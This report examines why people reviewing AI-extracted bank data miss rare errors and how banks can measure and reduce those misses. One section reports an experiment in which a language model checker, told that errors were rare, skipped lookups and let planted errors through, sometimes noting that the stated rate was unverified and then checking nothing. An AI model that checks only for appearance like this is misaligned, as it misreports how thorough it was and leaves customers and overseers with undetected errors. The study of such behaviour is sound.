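Majority voting lowers the miss rate when each person misses fewer than half of the targets and raises it when each misses more than half. Three people who each miss 40% of targets miss 35% by majority vote, but three who each miss 60% miss 65%, and adding more voters like them raises that rate further. An organisation that wants to catch rare errors should therefore be wary of requiring most reviewers to flag a field before it checks that field again.

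Feedback about where people have looked seems less useful than feedback about what they have missed. Becker and colleagues cite two studies that used eye tracking to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. This did not make them search more thoroughly, and they missed rare targets as often as before. Highlighting unchecked fields on a screen might have as little effect.

### Telling people that they miss too much

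False feedback can also lower the criterion. On 20% of the displays without a target, Schwark and colleagues told people who had correctly answered "absent" that they had missed one. People then missed fewer real targets and made more false alarms. They also earned and lost points for their answers, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested false feedback without points. People without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. Four times during the task, two groups saw a message saying that most people miss 20% of cancers and giving a made-up figure for their own miss rate. That figure averaged 40% in one group and 16.5% in the other. A third group saw no message.

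People who saw bad scores missed fewer cancers than those who saw no message, but they also made more false alarms and took longer to answer "absent". Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Good scores had no reliable effect. In a second experiment, some people saw bad scores for both misses and false alarms. Their false alarms rose, and their misses did not fall reliably.

A bank could copy this by telling reviewers that they miss twice as many errors as their colleagues, but it would be lying to its staff about their work. Reviewers who found out would have reason to doubt every later score, including the true ones. Until then, some might worry about their jobs or look for another. The experiment lasted one session and could not measure any of this, though people with bad scores did report less motivation and effort at the end. (They may have reported less effort because they believed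 they had done badly, since they had in fact searched for longer.)

False feedback may also be unnecessary. Reviewers seldom learn about their misses, so a true figure could be unwelcome news. If a bank plants 50 errors in a reviewer's work and the reviewer misses 15, the bank can truthfully report a miss rate of 30%. Kunar and colleagues did not test true scores, so it is unclear whether they would have the same effect. A true score would at least improve when the reviewer did, whereas the made-up scores stayed near 40% however well people performed.

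Even accurate scores can lead reviewers to change too many correct values if the scores count only missed errors, because the feedback gives them no reason to avoid it. If some of the seeded test items are correct, the bank can also count how many of those reviewers wrongly change.

### Reasons and pledges

Kunar and colleagues also tried to motivate people without using false scores. In one version, people read a short statement about why rare targets matter, then signed a pledge to search as well as they could. In another, people read a longer, more emotional text about breast cancer and how their work might help save lives. A comparison group read a neutral text. Each group had 20 people.

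| What people received | Task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad scores for misses | Mammograms | Fewer | More |
| Bad scores for misses and false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | More |
| Short statement and pledge | Letters | Fewer | No reliable change |
| Short statement and pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Emotional text | Mammograms | Fewer | No reliable change |

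The pledge helped only with the letter task, perhaps because people searching the mammograms already cared about finding cancers. But the emotional text helped with mammograms, so those people can't have been trying as hard as they could. The experiments don't show that signing matters, because the people who didn't sign the statement didn't read it either. With 20 people in each group and 20 targets per person, some of these differences between tasks could be due to chance.

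A bank could give reviewers an honest explanation of why errors matter at little cost or risk. For example, it could show them what happened to a customer whose income was recorded with one wrong digit. It is unknown whether the effect would outlast a session of 500 images, and reviewers who read the same message every morning for a year may stop noticing it.

### Paying for rare targets

In signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so rewards and penalties should be able to offset the effect of rarity. Navalpakkam and colleagues found in 2009 that such incentives reduced the low-prevalence effect when people searched for a line at a particular angle. Participants lost more points for missing the line than for a false alarm, and gained more for finding it than for correctly answering "absent".

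Rewards had less effect in a task with several targets. In the online experiment reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people search displays for three household objects, such as a kettle or a helmet. Half of the displays contained one of the three. The most common object appeared in 70% of those displays and the rarest in 10%. People earned points for correct answers given within one second, and the points were entries in a lottery with £25 prizes.

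In one experiment, the rarest object was worth seven points, the next rarest two points, and the most common one point. In another, with different people, every object was worth two points. When rare objects earned more, people still missed them more often than common ones, but the gap was smaller. The points exactly offset rarity, since an object that was seven times rarer was worth seven times as much. If people had cared only about their total points, rarity should have had no effect.

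Hadjipanayi and colleagues designed their equal-points experiment as a comparison for their other experiment, but they added the statistical analysis comparing the two only after seeing the results. They call for a direct test within a single experiment. They also mention two earlier studies that disagree on whether rewards help people find rare targets. Half of the displays in Hadjipanayi and colleagues' experiments contained some target, so participants never faced the long runs of "absent" answers that reviewers of accurate data do.

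The one-second limit itself made people answer faster and make more errors than people in an earlier experiment with neither rewards nor a deadline. A bank that pays a bonus for accurate fields, but only to reviewers who meet a daily quota, would combine rewards and time pressure in much the same way.

Payments also affect how many correct values reviewers change. Suppose a reviewer earns *R* for catching an error and loses *P* for wrongly changing a correct value. To earn the most, the reviewer should change a doubtful value whenever the chance that it is wrong is greater than *P* / (*R* + *P*). This threshold is 50% if *R* and *P* are equal. If *R* is nine times *P*, it falls to 10%, so the reviewer should change many values that are probably right. With no penalty, the reviewer should change every doubtful value.

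For clearly printed fields, what matters more is whether a bonus makes reviewers compare more of them. At 1% prevalence, a bonus of £1 for each error found is worth at most a penny per comparison. If a better model halves the number of errors, the bonus must double to keep that value. Hadjipanayi and colleagues doubt that airports or hospitals could afford such rewards, and suggest using them in training instead. Seeding errors is a cheaper way to keep rewards frequent. If reviewers earn the same bonus for seeded errors as for real ones, and seeding raises prevalence to 10%, a bonus of 10p is again worth at most a penny per comparison.

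## Trials of changing how the check is organised

An organisation can change the task itself instead of trying to make one reviewer more alert. For example, it can add a second reader, have someone retype the values, or give part of the checking to an AI model.

### A second reader

Two reviewers check the same file separately, each missing 30% of the errors, and the bank looks again at any field that either of them reports. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses were independent, that would happen to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of errors. But people tend to miss the same difficult items. If *m* is each person's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

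share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.4, two such reviewers would both miss about 17% of errors.

In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips had people without medical training look for cancers in 1,000 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. Participants got no feedback but could correct an answer during the next image. In one experiment, 12 pairs sat at the same screen and agreed aloud on each answer. In another, 12 pairs worked in separate rooms, and the researchers counted a cancer as found if either person had reported it. Everyone also did the task alone.

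| Arrangement | Misses alone | Misses in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same room, before corrections | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| Same room, after corrections | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Separate rooms, after corrections | 6.5% | 0% |

If two independent readers each miss 6.5% of cancers, both will miss about 0.4%, or about one of the 240 cancers shown to these pairs, so the observed zero is close to the expected number.

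Pairs in the same room did no better than single readers until they corrected their answers. Pairs then corrected 84% of their misses, compared with 52% for people working alone. A partner may therefore help mainly by noticing when the person at the keyboard presses the wrong key. Kunar and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to better sensitivity, perhaps because partners could discuss suspicious areas or tried harder with someone else present, but their statistical evidence for a gain in sensitivity was weak.

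In a third experiment, 24 people worked in separate rooms and looked for several kinds of mass, which made the task harder. Individuals missed 17.1% of the cancers. Pairs missed 7.5% if both people saw the images in the same order, and 4.2% if one saw them in reverse order. The average for pairs, 5.8%, is twice the rate expected if the two people's misses were independent, and implies a correlation of about 0.2 between their misses. This correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on 14 cancers that both people missed.

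Reversing the order was meant to stop two tired readers from reaching the same images at the end of a session. The difference between the orders was not statistically significant, and an earlier clinical trial also found that order made little difference to the number of cancers detected. However, the experiment had only six pairs for each order, and the batches in the clinical trial took only about 20 minutes to read.

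Wolfe and colleagues had less success when they tried pairs of readers on luggage images in 2007. Kunar and colleagues say the pairs missed slightly fewer targets, whereas Becker and colleagues list the result as a failure to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Both can be true if pairs also did slightly better at high prevalence. Kunar and colleagues point out that the luggage experiments did not separate slips of the finger from failures to see the target. This is a plausible reason for the weaker result, because in Kunar and colleagues' own experiments, pairs sharing a screen gained nothing until they could correct their slips.

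Clinical evidence is also mixed. One review found that double reading detected more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, while a later review of digital mammography found no reliable difference in either. Clinics can't directly count the cancers that both readers miss.

Acting on either reader's report also increases false alarms. In the harder experiment, individuals reported a mass in 6.7% of the images without one. With two independent readers, at least one would report a mass in about 13% of those images. Breast-screening services often send disagreements to a third reader, and a bank could do the same. Changing a field only when both reviewers report it would reduce false alarms, but more errors would get through than with one reviewer.

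A second reviewer spends more time per error caught than the first. At ten seconds per field, one reviewer takes 28 hours to check 10,000 fields and catches 70 of 100 errors, or one every 24 minutes. A second reviewer would spend another 28 hours and catch 21 more errors if the two reviewers' misses were independent, or about 13 if the correlation between their misses were 0.4. Each extra error would therefore take between 80 minutes and more than two hours to catch.

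The second reviewer should also start from the software's original output. If they instead receive a file in which the first reviewer has corrected 70 of the 100 errors, only 30 remain in 10,000 fields, a prevalence of 0.3%. They may also check less carefully if they know that a colleague has approved the file. In the experiment with separate rooms, knowing that someone else would see the same images did not reliably change how quickly participants answered, but they were strangers in a laboratory, not colleagues who had learned to rely on each other.

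### Typing the values again

In double entry, people check only the fields where two entries disagree, instead of searching thousands of correct fields for a few wrong ones. With extracted data, a typist can enter the values without seeing the software's output, and a program can then compare the two sets.

In double entry, a typist enters the same fields as the software without seeing its values, and someone then settles the disagreements. If the software makes 100 errors in 10,000 fields and the typist makes 50 in other fields, there are 150 disagreements, and the software is wrong in two thirds of them. Every disagreement contains an error, so the person settling them has no reason to expect both versions to be correct. The typist can't skip a field without leaving a blank, and can't defer to values that are hidden. Double entry therefore addresses the rarity of errors, skipped comparisons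 and automation complacency.

This may explain why double entry beat other methods in Barchard's and Kawado's experiments. Double entry can also reveal omissions. If the software drops a row from a list of transactions and the typist enters it, the comparison program finds a row with no match.

The program can't detect an error that both versions share, and the typist is likely to misread some of the same faint digits as the software. If the typist's errors fell at random, one would match a software error in only about half of batches this size. If the typist instead repeats five of the software's errors, the program finds 140 disagreements and misses those five. If the person settling the disagreements gets 5% of them wrong, another seven errors remain, for a total of 12. An ordinary review with a 30% miss rate would leave 30.

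Typing 10,000 fields at 15 seconds each would take 42 hours, while comparing them would take 28. The extra time would defeat much of the purpose of buying extraction software. A bank could instead retype only the fields where an error does the most harm. If it chose three fields out of 40, such as income, account number and date of birth, the typing would take about three hours.

The program also has to ignore harmless differences in format. If it treats "3 April 1980" and "1980-04-03" as different dates, it will send people many disagreements in which both versions are right. With 500 of these added to the original 150, the software would be wrong in only 15% of the cases sent for a decision. People might then start to assume that disagreements are only about format.

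### Checking only the doubtful fields

A program can also make errors less rare for reviewers by sending them only the fields that look doubtful. In a batch of 10,000 fields with 100 errors, the most doubtful 10% of fields might contain 70 of the errors. Prevalence in the reviewers' queue would then be 7% instead of 1%. The other 30 errors would enter the database without being reviewed.

| Fields that people check | Miss rate among those fields | Errors outside the queue | Errors missed in the queue | Errors left |
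|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 30% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| The most doubtful 1,000 | 30% | 30 | 21 | 51 |
| The most doubtful 1,000 | 15% | 30 | About 11 | About 41 |
| The most doubtful 1,000 | 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

With this quality of sorting, even perfect reviewers would only match the accuracy of a full review, but they would need less than three hours instead of 28. Better sorting could also improve accuracy. If the queue contained 90 of the 100 errors and reviewers missed 15% of those, about 24 errors would remain.

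The signal detection formulas give a similar comparison for doubtful fields that are hard to judge. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 who tries to get as many answers right as possible misses 51% of errors at 1% prevalence and 26% at 7%. Checking everything would leave 51 of the 100 errors, while checking only the queue would leave about 48 and take a tenth of the work. The reviewer misses a smaller share of the errors in the queue because prevalence is higher there, and this offsets the errors outside the queue that nobody checks.

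Errors occur in 0.33% of the remaining 9,000 fields, so a reviewer who misses 30% of errors would catch one for every 71 minutes of work, compared with one about every three and a half minutes in the queue. Checking the remaining fields is worthwhile if an uncorrected error would cost the bank or its customer more than 71 minutes of a reviewer's pay, as a wrong account number well might.

The bank also needs evidence that the unchecked fields are as accurate as it thinks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rule for how many fields to test. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given limit, an organisation must check about three divided by that limit and find no errors. For a limit of 0.5%, that means checking about 600 fields. The evidence applies only to the kind of document tested, and a new form or software version would need another test.

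Errors outside the review queue may also differ from those in it. Software may give a smudged digit a low confidence score, but it may score net pay copied cleanly into the gross pay field as highly as a correct value. The errors left after selective review could then be mostly plausible ones, which are also hard to notice later.

### Asking which item is most suspicious

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose the item in each display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present. In three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, ordinary instructions produced a strong low-prevalence effect, but the researchers detected no such effect with the new instructions.

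The question does not offer "absent" as an answer, so people cannot give that answer too early or press its key out of habit. They also don't have to decide how much evidence is enough. But the choices are of little use alone because, as Becker and colleagues point out, an airport using this method would have to deal with a suspicious item in every bag.

Gillies and Kosovicheva, in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, added the yes-or-no decision that an airport would need. People clicked on the most T-like shape in a display, then said whether it was a T. They were less likely to recognise a T when Ts were rare. In another experiment, people watched road videos, clicked on the most hazardous place and said whether a driver would need to respond. They located hazards equally well at low and high prevalence, but their yes-or-no answers still showed the low-prevalence effect.

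The yes-or-no step might do less harm in document review, where most errors are obvious once someone compares the value with the page. A reviewer could look at ten fields at a time and choose the one most likely to be wrong, and a second person could then check that field. If 100 errors were scattered at random over 10,000 fields, about 96 of the 1,000 groups would contain at least one. If the first reviewer chose a wrong field every time a group contained one, nearly 10% of the fields the second person checked would be wrong. When the handwriting is faint, the second person would still be unsure, and the low-prevalence effect could return.

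None of the participants in these experiments worked with documents. The method also lets a reviewer choose the strangest-looking value in each group without reading the page, and so miss a plausible income copied from the wrong line. Errors sometimes cluster, and the reviewer can choose only one field even if eight of the ten are wrong, so finding an error should lead to a check of the whole group.

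### Changing the pace and order of the check

Slowing people down does little to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which Wolfe's team made people wait before they could answer, and the effect remained. Showing people half of each display at a time also failed to reduce it. Filming people as they searched helped them find more targets overall, but did not shrink the difference between how often they found rare and common targets.

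Making people wait before they answer does not ensure that they look at the field they are checking. A bank could disable the "confirm" button for five seconds on every field, but a reviewer could spend those seconds looking at the next field, or at nothing in particular. If the delay added five seconds to each of 10,000 fields, the review would take about 14 hours longer.

The timing of the computer's help may matter more. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, showed people 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box correctly marked 60 of the cancers. The box was in the wrong place for another 20, and there was no box for the remaining 20. A quarter of the images without a cancer also had a box.

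In the first experiment, boxes either appeared with the image or were available on request after a first answer. When the boxes were optional, people asked for them on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared at once, but made false alarms on 17% of images instead of 30%. Many people answered implausibly fast, and Kunar discarded 14% of responses for being too fast or too slow.

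In the second experiment, everyone saw the boxes, either at once or after giving a first answer. People missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared at once and 21% when they appeared later, with no reliable difference in false alarms. The delay helped most when the box was in the wrong place. When the box was correct, however, the delay raised misses from 6% to 11%.

That last benefit is hard to interpret. People gave their second answer in about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they were not searching the image again. Kunar suggests that they trusted the computer to have found something they had missed. People never had to point to the cancer, so anyone who changed an answer to "present" because of a misplaced box got credit for finding it. But if that were the whole explanation, misplaced boxes should also have caused more false alarms when they appeared later,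 and they did not.

A reviewer of extracted data normally sees the software's answer from the start, as people did when the boxes appeared at once. To delay this, the bank would have to hide each value until the reviewer had read the page, which would take nearly as long as retyping the value. Delaying only the coloured marks on doubtful fields would be easier. The reviewer would go through the file once without marks, then return to the marked fields. But some reviewers might check less carefully the first time because they knew the marks were coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who were given computer marks looked at less of an image before the marks appeared than readers who had no such help.

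Participants seldom used the optional boxes, and a button that opens the relevant part of the page will not help reviewers who seldom press it. Review software should therefore show that part automatically.

### A model as the second checker

A language model can compare every field with the page without getting tired, and at a small fraction of the cost of a second person, but whether it does so depends on its instructions. In an experiment from October 2026, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs containing nine figures about three companies. Some briefs had one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The model could look up the correct figures one line at a time in the companies' official filings, which were too recent to be in its training data. In its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. On that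 basis, checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

The main comparison used the same 40 briefs three times. Twelve of them contained an error.

| What the model was told about the error rate | Reviews without a lookup | Planted errors that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, which was true | 0 of 40 | 0 of 12 |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 of 12 |
| 3%, with advice to treat such claims as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 7 of 12 |

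The model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, and the 16 errors it missed were all in briefs where it had not looked up such a line. These misses were equivalent to a human checker skipping a comparison rather than making an error of judgment. Advising the model to distrust the stated error rate helped little. In 26 reviews, it wrote that the 3% rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

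The model's checking was reasonable under its instructions, since a full check would have been too expensive if the error rate had really been 3%. The real rate was 30% throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of a false expectation rather than of rarity itself. It also tested only one model, on planted errors, with explicit prices that a bank might not include. Still, it gives a bank a reason not to tell a checking model that the extraction is 99% accurate. When Lijo gave the model no information about the accuracy of the drafts, it checked every line of all 20 briefs in that part of the experiment.

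A bank can avoid the problem more reliably if a program requests a separate comparison for each field, so that the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the model. The program can also record whether the model retrieved the relevant line.

Adding a checker is worth the cost only if the drafts contain errors. In Lijo's experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. The final briefs had no errors under either method.

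Models have more trouble checking for missing facts than for added or altered ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested them on pairs of medical consultation notes that were identical except for a flaw in one. Across eight ways of setting up the check, models gave the flawed note a lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when a fact was missing, where 50% is chance.

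Models detected omissions better when told to list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes; another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not make the models usable detectors of omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a person and a model might usefully check the same document.

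Extracted data should be easier to check than medical notes in one respect, because a form has a fixed set of fields and a program can find every blank. But a list of transactions has no fixed length, so a model asked whether the list is complete has the same difficulty as with the notes. A better method would be to have the model list the transactions on the page without seeing the extracted version, and have a program match the two lists.

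This amounts to double entry with a model in place of the typist. It would take far less time than 42 hours of typing, and people would only have to settle the disagreements. But it works only if the two versions are independent. Kawado's operators were worse at catching their own errors, and a model that checks its own extraction might likewise repeat a misreading. Even two different models may make the same mistake, and the program would then find no disagreement to send to a person.

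## How an organisation can measure what its reviewers miss

Most organisations log the errors their reviewers correct, but the log doesn't include the errors they miss. Suppose a bank's reviewers correct 70 of 10,000 fields. The software may have made 70 errors and the reviewers caught them all, or it may have made 350 and they missed 280. If corrections later fall from 70 to 35, either the software has improved or the reviewers are checking less carefully.

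If *p* is the share of fields the software gets wrong, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the share of correct fields that reviewers wrongly change, then

share of fields changed = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The log gives the left-hand side, which isn't enough to work out three unknowns.

Other records have similar gaps. Customers complain about some errors, but one whose income is recorded as too high may be happy with the larger loan. Timings can reveal a reviewer who approved forty fields in ten seconds, but one who took five minutes may have spent most of it on a single page. A signature on every file shows only that someone approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) likewise argues that having a person oversee an AI agent doesn't make the oversight reliable.

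### Seeding errors

If a bank plants known errors in the work, it can count how many its reviewers miss. The number it needs depends on the expected miss rate *m* and the acceptable margin of error *E*. At 95% confidence,

number of seeded errors = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *E*².

For a miss rate of 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 323. Halving the margin requires four times as many, about 1,300.

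Scores for individual reviewers are therefore imprecise. If a reviewer misses 15 of 50 seeded errors, the true miss rate could be from about 17% to 43%. A colleague who misses 10 of 50 may be no better. Pooling a team's results helps, but the formula treats every seeded error as a separate trial. If only four people check all 323, and they differ widely, their pooled miss rate may not represent the rest of the department.

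Seeding also changes the prevalence of errors, which may change the miss rate. The table assumes that the software gets 1% of fields wrong and that reviewers spend ten seconds on each field.

| Fields seeded | Prevalence during the test | Fields needed for 323 seeded errors | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 6% | 6,460 | 18 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 32,300 | 90 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 323,000 | 900 hours |

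Seeding one field in 100 roughly doubles the prevalence. For the ideal reviewer with a d′ of 3, that change alone lowers the miss rate from 51% to 42%, a bigger difference than the 5-point margin. The effect on real reviewers may be smaller, but it would probably make them look better than they normally are. Seeding one field in 1,000 nearly avoids the problem, though only a large department would collect enough results in a reasonable time. (The hours in the table are mostly ordinary work that the reviewers would do anyway.)

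The distortion matters less if the bank seeds errors all year. Its reviewers then always work at 2% prevalence, so the test measures their usual performance. A miss rate from a one-week test may no longer apply once the seeding stops.

The seeded errors also have to include the same types of error as the software makes, in the same proportions. Suppose that 60 of every 100 real errors are misread characters and 40 are values taken from the wrong place, and that reviewers miss 20% of the first type and 45% of the second. They miss 12 of the first and 18 of the second, or 30% overall. A bank that seeded only misread characters would measure a miss rate of 20%.

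### Checking passed work again

An organisation can also draw a random sample of finished fields and have someone else compare them with the documents. This uses the software's real errors and leaves their prevalence in the reviewers' work unchanged. But those errors are rare, so collecting 323 of them at 1% prevalence would require re-checking about 32,300 fields, which would take about 90 hours at ten seconds each.

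A smaller sample is enough if the bank mainly wants to know how many fields are still wrong. If the residual error rate is 0.3%, a sample of about 11,500 fields can estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points. The bank can then combine this estimate with its log to get a rough miss rate. If reviewers correctly changed 0.7% of fields and between 0.2% and 0.4% are still wrong, they missed between 22% and 36% of the errors.

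The person doing the re-check will miss some errors too, especially because so few remain. Suppose the first review caught 70 errors and left 30 in 10,000 fields, and the second person misses 30% of those 30. The second person finds 21, so the bank calculates a miss rate of 21 / (70 + 21), or 23%, when the true rate is 30%. The re-check therefore has to be more thorough than the review it is testing. For example, the second person could type the values without seeing the software's output.

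American states are unusually thorough in re-checking food assistance payments. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how states draw a random sample of households each month, and auditors re-examine the case files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits.

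Some states also have experienced staff check cases before payment. In one state, these staff took less than five minutes per case to check income. The audits show how much error remains in the payments, but a state would need to match them to records of the earlier checks to learn how much the staff missed. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of such checks, a reviewer who looks at one part of a case has a 50% chance of correcting its errors, or an 80% chance of correcting an error that an AI system has flagged, but both figures are assumptions rather than measurements.

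The food assistance audits also find errors that no document could reveal, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. A bank testing its reviewers should leave out such errors, because nobody could catch them by comparing a field with the page.

### Comparing two reviewers

If two people check the same batch independently, an organisation can estimate how many errors they both missed. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way ecologists count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

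Suppose one reviewer finds 70 errors, the other finds 60, and 45 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 45 of the first reviewer's 70 errors, or 64%. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the rest, then 60 is 64% of the total:

estimated total = (70 × 60) / 45 ≈ 93.

Together the reviewers found 70 + 60 − 45 = 85 different errors, and both missed an estimated 8 more. The estimated miss rate is 25% for the first reviewer and 36% for the second. With numbers this small, the total number of errors could plausibly be from 85 to about 101, even if the reviewers' misses are independent.

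The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the software also dropped 20 rows from lists of transactions, and neither reviewer checks for missing rows. The reviewers still find 70 and 60 errors, with 45 in common, so the estimate is still 93. But the true total is about 113, and 28 errors have escaped both reviewers, not the estimated 8. The first reviewer's true miss rate is 38%.

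A general tendency to miss the same difficult errors has a similar effect. If two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.4, about 17 errors escape both. Both reviewers find about 57 of the same errors, which gives an estimated total of 85. Together they find about 83 different errors, so the bank would conclude that only about 3 had escaped, when the true number is about 17.

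False alarms make the estimate too high instead. If each reviewer also reports ten correct fields as errors, and no field appears in both sets of ten, the formula becomes (80 × 70) / 45 and the estimate rises to 124. Someone therefore has to verify each reported error before the bank does the calculation. The estimate is also too high if the reviewers concentrate on different kinds of field, for example one on dates and the other on amounts, because they then find fewer errors in common.

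This method costs little extra for a bank that already has two people check each file. It is more trustworthy if the two people work differently, because they are then less likely to miss the same errors. For example, one could compare values on the screen while the other types them from the page. Deliberately removing a few rows from the extracted data would also show whether both reviewers overlook missing rows.

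### From the miss rate to the errors that remain

Once a bank knows the miss rate, it can calculate how many fields are still wrong after review:

residual error rate = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If the software gets 1% of fields wrong and reviewers miss 30% of the errors but change no correct values, 0.3% of fields are still wrong after review. With 40 fields per file and independent errors, about 11% of files still contain at least one error. If the miss rate has a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way, between 0.25% and 0.35% of fields are still wrong.

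When the bank installs better software, it can't assume the old miss rate still applies, because reviewers may miss a larger share of errors once errors are rarer.

The miss rate can rise even if reviewers check exactly as they did before, because new software may fix mainly the errors they were good at catching. Suppose it eliminates 50 of the 60 misread characters in the earlier example of 10,000 fields, but none of the 40 values from the wrong place. Reviewers now miss 2 of the 10 remaining misread characters and, as before, 18 of the 40 misplaced values. That is 20 of 50 errors, or 40%, and the residual error rate is 0.2%.

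A test with the old mix of seeded errors would still give a miss rate of 30%, so the bank needs a new sample of the software's errors before it repeats the test. Collecting that sample takes more work, because 323 real errors at 0.5% prevalence are spread over about 64,600 fields. The bank would need about 350 seeded errors before the change and another 350 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%.

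### What banks say they do

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey in which the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. The most common answer, from 34%, was that reviewers defer to the software instead of using their own judgment. Another 27% chose misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% "shadow AI". The survey measured how many respondents saw deference as the greatest risk, but not how often reviewers defer.

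Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told American Banker that AI output had become so good that "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should." He was describing a risk he sees and gave no miss rate for his bank.

Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in the article, recommends seeding errors, tracking how many of them reviewers catch, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. He also suggests auditing AI output for errors that reviewers missed and finding out why. The article doesn't name a bank that does either. Reporting results for the team as a whole makes statistical sense because individual scores are so imprecise.

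Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check the AI's work. He sees it as a sign of complacency if they are confident but often wrong. But a bank can't know how often they are wrong without seeding errors or re-checking their work. A reviewer who is confident but wrong may also have checked carefully and misread a faint 7.

Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University's business school, told American Banker that people struggle to find errors as rare as one in 10,000 or one in a million. It is also hard to measure how many errors people miss at those rates. If one field in 10,000 were wrong, a bank would have to re-check more than three million fields to collect 323 errors, which would take about 9,000 hours at ten seconds per field. Seeding errors would be quicker, but even one planted error per 1,000 fields would make errors eleven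 times as common.

### What bank supervisors ask for

In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which deals with the harm a bank can suffer from relying on its models. Its sections on validation, monitoring and governance do not recommend measuring a reviewer miss rate. The new guidance, which replaced guidance from 2011, sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover extraction by a vision-language model. For tools outside its scope, it leaves banks to choose appropriate controls through their own risk management.

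In the closest passage, the Federal Reserve says that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, comparing the model's output with real outcomes helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment. The passage is about the experts who help design the model, not the staff who check its output.

A newer framework does cover generative AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, published it for its examiners in November 2026. The OCC lists human review among the controls a bank may use, and says that testing, documentation and audits provide evidence that controls continue to work. An examiner could reasonably ask for such evidence about human review. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that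 the framework creates no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The law firm's summary also says that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which would suit a bank worried about rare extraction errors.

The Daily Record (2026) cites three unnamed sources who say that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks how they use AI in lending and identity checks, and what guardrails and human oversight they have. A bank could answer by describing its review process, even if it doesn't know how many errors its reviewers miss.

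In Singapore, where OCBC is based, the central bank issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the guidelines take effect from October 2027 and call for clear accountability and for managing risks throughout an AI system's life.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The board favours limiting what AI agents may do over having people approve each decision, because reviewing every decision becomes impractical as their number grows. It expects banks to need AI systems that monitor the agents and alert people to problems, while people and institutions remain accountable.
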